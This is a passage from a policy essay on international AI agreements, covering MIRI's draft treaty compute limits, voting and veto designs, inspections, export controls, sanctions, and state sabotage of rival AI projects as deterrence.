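Limiting the joint laboratory itself would help more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Bilge's proposal for a laboratory that would take over all training above 10²³ FLOP, with a ban on any run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That ceiling is a quarter of the compute that the largest company runs now use, so companies would have to give up larger training runs than the laboratory itself could do.

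### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

Several plans use a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but attach very different consequences to it. In Trager and colleagues' example, a developer needs a licence to exceed it. Under MAGIC, only the joint laboratory may exceed it. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody may exceed it, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

| Training run in MIRI's draft | Rule |
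|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs starting at about a hundredth of the size of today's largest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the permitted computing power to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

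Countries would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone secretly training a dangerous model on a small cluster would therefore need years, unless better methods reduced the compute required.

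Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, damage the industry and give up the American lead. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and that the halt might have to last for decades. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1%, or expects safety research to take two years, could reasonably reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also say the political will does not exist, so they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

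Critics might also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly close, because the surveillance would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, while the tyranny it is meant to prevent might never happen.

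The draft treaty has no end date, and its council must agree unanimously to amend it, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force after the danger had passed. An expiry date would remove this problem, but it would also let either government end the restrictions by refusing to renew the treaty. A ten-year term with a review every three years might be a tolerable compromise.

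### Two countries or everyone

The United States and China could reach an agreement faster by themselves than in a conference of 193 governments, but they would need other countries to sustain it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

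Countries other than the United States and China would need a reason to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. MIRI's draft is fairer in one respect, because its limits would apply to the United States and China too. But those two would also control the council, and their amendments would bind every other member, so countries such as India or France would have to accept future restrictions without a vote on them. Ho and colleagues warn more generally that a small group can make decisions easily but may find it harder to recruit countries later.

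A better starting group would include the places that make advanced chips and the machines and memory they depend on: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Without their help, nobody could track new chips reliably. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a state. But Scher and colleagues point out that although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States. An AI agency could copy that arrangement.

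### Who can block a decision

Vetoes reassure powerful countries by letting them block decisions, but this can also make an agency useless. MIRI's draft treaty allows surprise inspections of suspected sites, but the council must approve each one unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this: it gives both countries all the information that the treaty's staff collect and lets each gather its own intelligence.

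The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a surprise inspection requested by any member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council (31 members) vote to stop it. An AI treaty could let an inspection proceed unless both the United States and China objected. MIRI's limit of 20 such inspections a year in each country would prevent harassment. If American intelligence had 40 equally suspicious sites in a country and only one was violating the treaty, 20 inspections would have an even chance of finding it. However, no country requested a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments may not dare to use even a good procedure.

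Weighted voting is an alternative to a formal veto. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), major decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States can block them because it has about 16.5%. If an AI agency used the same majority, which countries could block decisions would depend heavily on how it distributed votes.

| Votes based on | US share | China's share | Which of the two could block alone |
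|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each of 193 countries | 0.5% | 0.5% | Neither |
| Economic output at market exchange rates | About 26% | About 17% | Both |
| Economic output adjusted for price differences | Just under 15% | Almost 20% | China |

Economists have good reasons to use either measure of output, so diplomats could argue about the choice for years. Votes based on computing power would be worse for China, because the United States has about three-quarters of the compute in the largest known clusters and could reach a two-thirds majority on its own.

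Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They caution that the great powers' interests differ more on AI than on nuclear energy, where all of them wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Different decisions probably need different voting rules. The United States and China will insist on a veto over limits that bind their own companies. But neither should be able to veto a site inspection or the inspectors' report, because inspections would do little to reassure either country if the other could suppress evidence against itself.

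### Which findings to publish

Publishing a finding against a country can hurt it economically without governments having to organise sanctions, because investors react on their own. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, keeps a public "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In a 2021 study for the IMF, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Investors would find it much harder to avoid the United States or China.

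But a public report on an AI laboratory could reveal its methods, show hackers which safeguard had failed or help an enemy choose targets. MIRI's draft would keep most details confidential, though the director-general could publish them if doing so might reduce the risk of extinction.

An agency could avoid most of the conflict by publishing its verdict but restricting access to the evidence. It would give the country concerned a few days to respond, then publish whether that country had broken the rules and which rule was at issue. Other governments could study the technical evidence in a secure room. Reports of accidents should stay confidential for longer, as in the incident channel.

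### Closing markets and withholding chips

Most countries would feel the loss of foreign markets long before any threat of force. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims. Their proposal would require each certified country to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Penalties would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the law.

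The system works only if enough countries take part. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a country 0.5% of its income, while losing every foreign market for its AI products would cost 2%. The country gains by complying only if certified countries make up more than a quarter of its foreign market. If they make up 40% and a member that accounts for half of that share leaves, the remaining 20% is too little to justify complying, and other countries may leave as well. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade. An American withdrawal could easily start one.

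Border officials would also struggle to tell whether a foreign company had used an uncertified AI model to design a car, and they could not stop anyone from downloading open weights. Restricting market access would work best against companies that sell AI services openly and need foreign customers.

Withholding chips hurts a country gradually, because the country keeps the chips it already has. If its compute would otherwise double every six months, a year-long ban would leave it with a quarter of the compute it would have had. That is a severe penalty in a long race, but a ban would not interrupt a 100-day training run that has already begun, so it cannot replace early detection.

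### Export controls as a lever and a grievance

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Washington could offer to ease these export controls in a negotiation. The controls also convince many Chinese officials that American talk of AI safety is an excuse to hold China back.

Washington has made the controls less useful for safety by changing them for unrelated reasons. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it let sales resume. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. None of these decisions depended on how safely Chinese companies developed AI, so China had no reason to expect safer behaviour to bring it more chips.

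The dispute remained unresolved in late 2026. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported new friction over American chip restrictions when the leaders met on 19 November. Their trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides might prefer to begin with something easier, such as farm trade. American officials had kept export controls out of September's AI talks.

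Keeping the incident channel separate from the chip dispute helped the two governments agree on it, because neither had to settle the dispute first. The same separation would not work for a treaty that limits frontier training, because China would be accepting inspections and a ceiling on its companies while the United States still restricted its access to chips. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, so China could meet every safety standard and still be refused.

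A better bargain would link the two. The United States could release a fixed number of chips each time China declared more data centres and admitted inspectors, and stop if China broke the rules. The chips would have to go to monitored sites, because Washington could not take them back. The instalments would also have to be small, because at the rate used above, 100,000 H100s could carry out three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

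American critics would object that this trades a lasting advantage for promises. The objection is reasonable as long as inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing. But the advantage may not last, since restrictions give China more reason to build its own chips. If China stopped needing foreign chips, Washington would lose its leverage and its best means of knowing how many chips China has.

### Sanctions and the Security Council

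Broader sanctions could freeze a country's assets, deny visas to its officials or cut its banks off from foreign ones. They could work against a small country with a secret data centre, but the United States and China can each do the other great harm. In October 2025 China announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and suspended them after Trump and Xi agreed a truce. Either government would hesitate to start another trade fight over a disputed training run.

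An agency could refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, but American and Chinese vetoes would rule out binding sanctions against the two countries that matter most. In an example Wasil gives, the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Washington imposed sanctions and Russia lost its seat on the executive council of the chemical weapons inspectorate, but the inspectorate opened no official investigation into the attacks.

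Wasil does not conclude that inspection agencies are useless. They give governments facts to act on, and their purpose could be to gain time for safety research rather than to prevent advanced AI forever. By that standard, an agency that worked for ten years and then failed might still have been worth creating.

An agreement would also need to deter countries from leaving. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up or destroy its large chip clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese engineers install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. Few generals would accept such a switch in computers their forces relied on, and a hacker who gained control of it could do enormous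 damage.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

If no court or council can restrain a great power, its rivals may try to do so themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, argue that the threat of sabotage already deters countries from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that feared a rival's project could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them.

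The paper recommends that governments make these threats clear in advance and build data centres away from cities. MIRI's draft includes a similar threat. If sanctions and other peaceful measures fail, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment behind a forbidden project. It must publicly state its target and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power whose data centres had been attacked would be strongly tempted to break that promise. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model counts as an armed attack.

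The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A country retaliates for a nuclear attack after it has happened, when there is little doubt about the facts. But it would have to sabotage an AI project before the system was finished, because afterwards the owner could copy the system to other sites. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, since developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, had destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges by 2010, but Iran later installed thousands more.

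Brundage describes a "last mile" problem that would make the decision to attack even harder. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest, and they might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research. Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could eventually watch for such changes. Until then, a government with only a few intercepted messages as evidence might have to choose between bombing a laboratory and ignoring it.

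When the stakes are very high, weak evidence can seem enough to justify an attack. Suppose a government puts the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 1,000 and the harm from a war at 200, and an attack would certainly stop the project but also start the war. Attacking looks worthwhile once the government thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project is real. If its estimates are accurate, about four out of five attacks made at 20% suspicion would hit a project that was no threat. Inspectors with no power to punish anyone would still remove the reason to attack if they reduced the suspicion from 25% to 5%.
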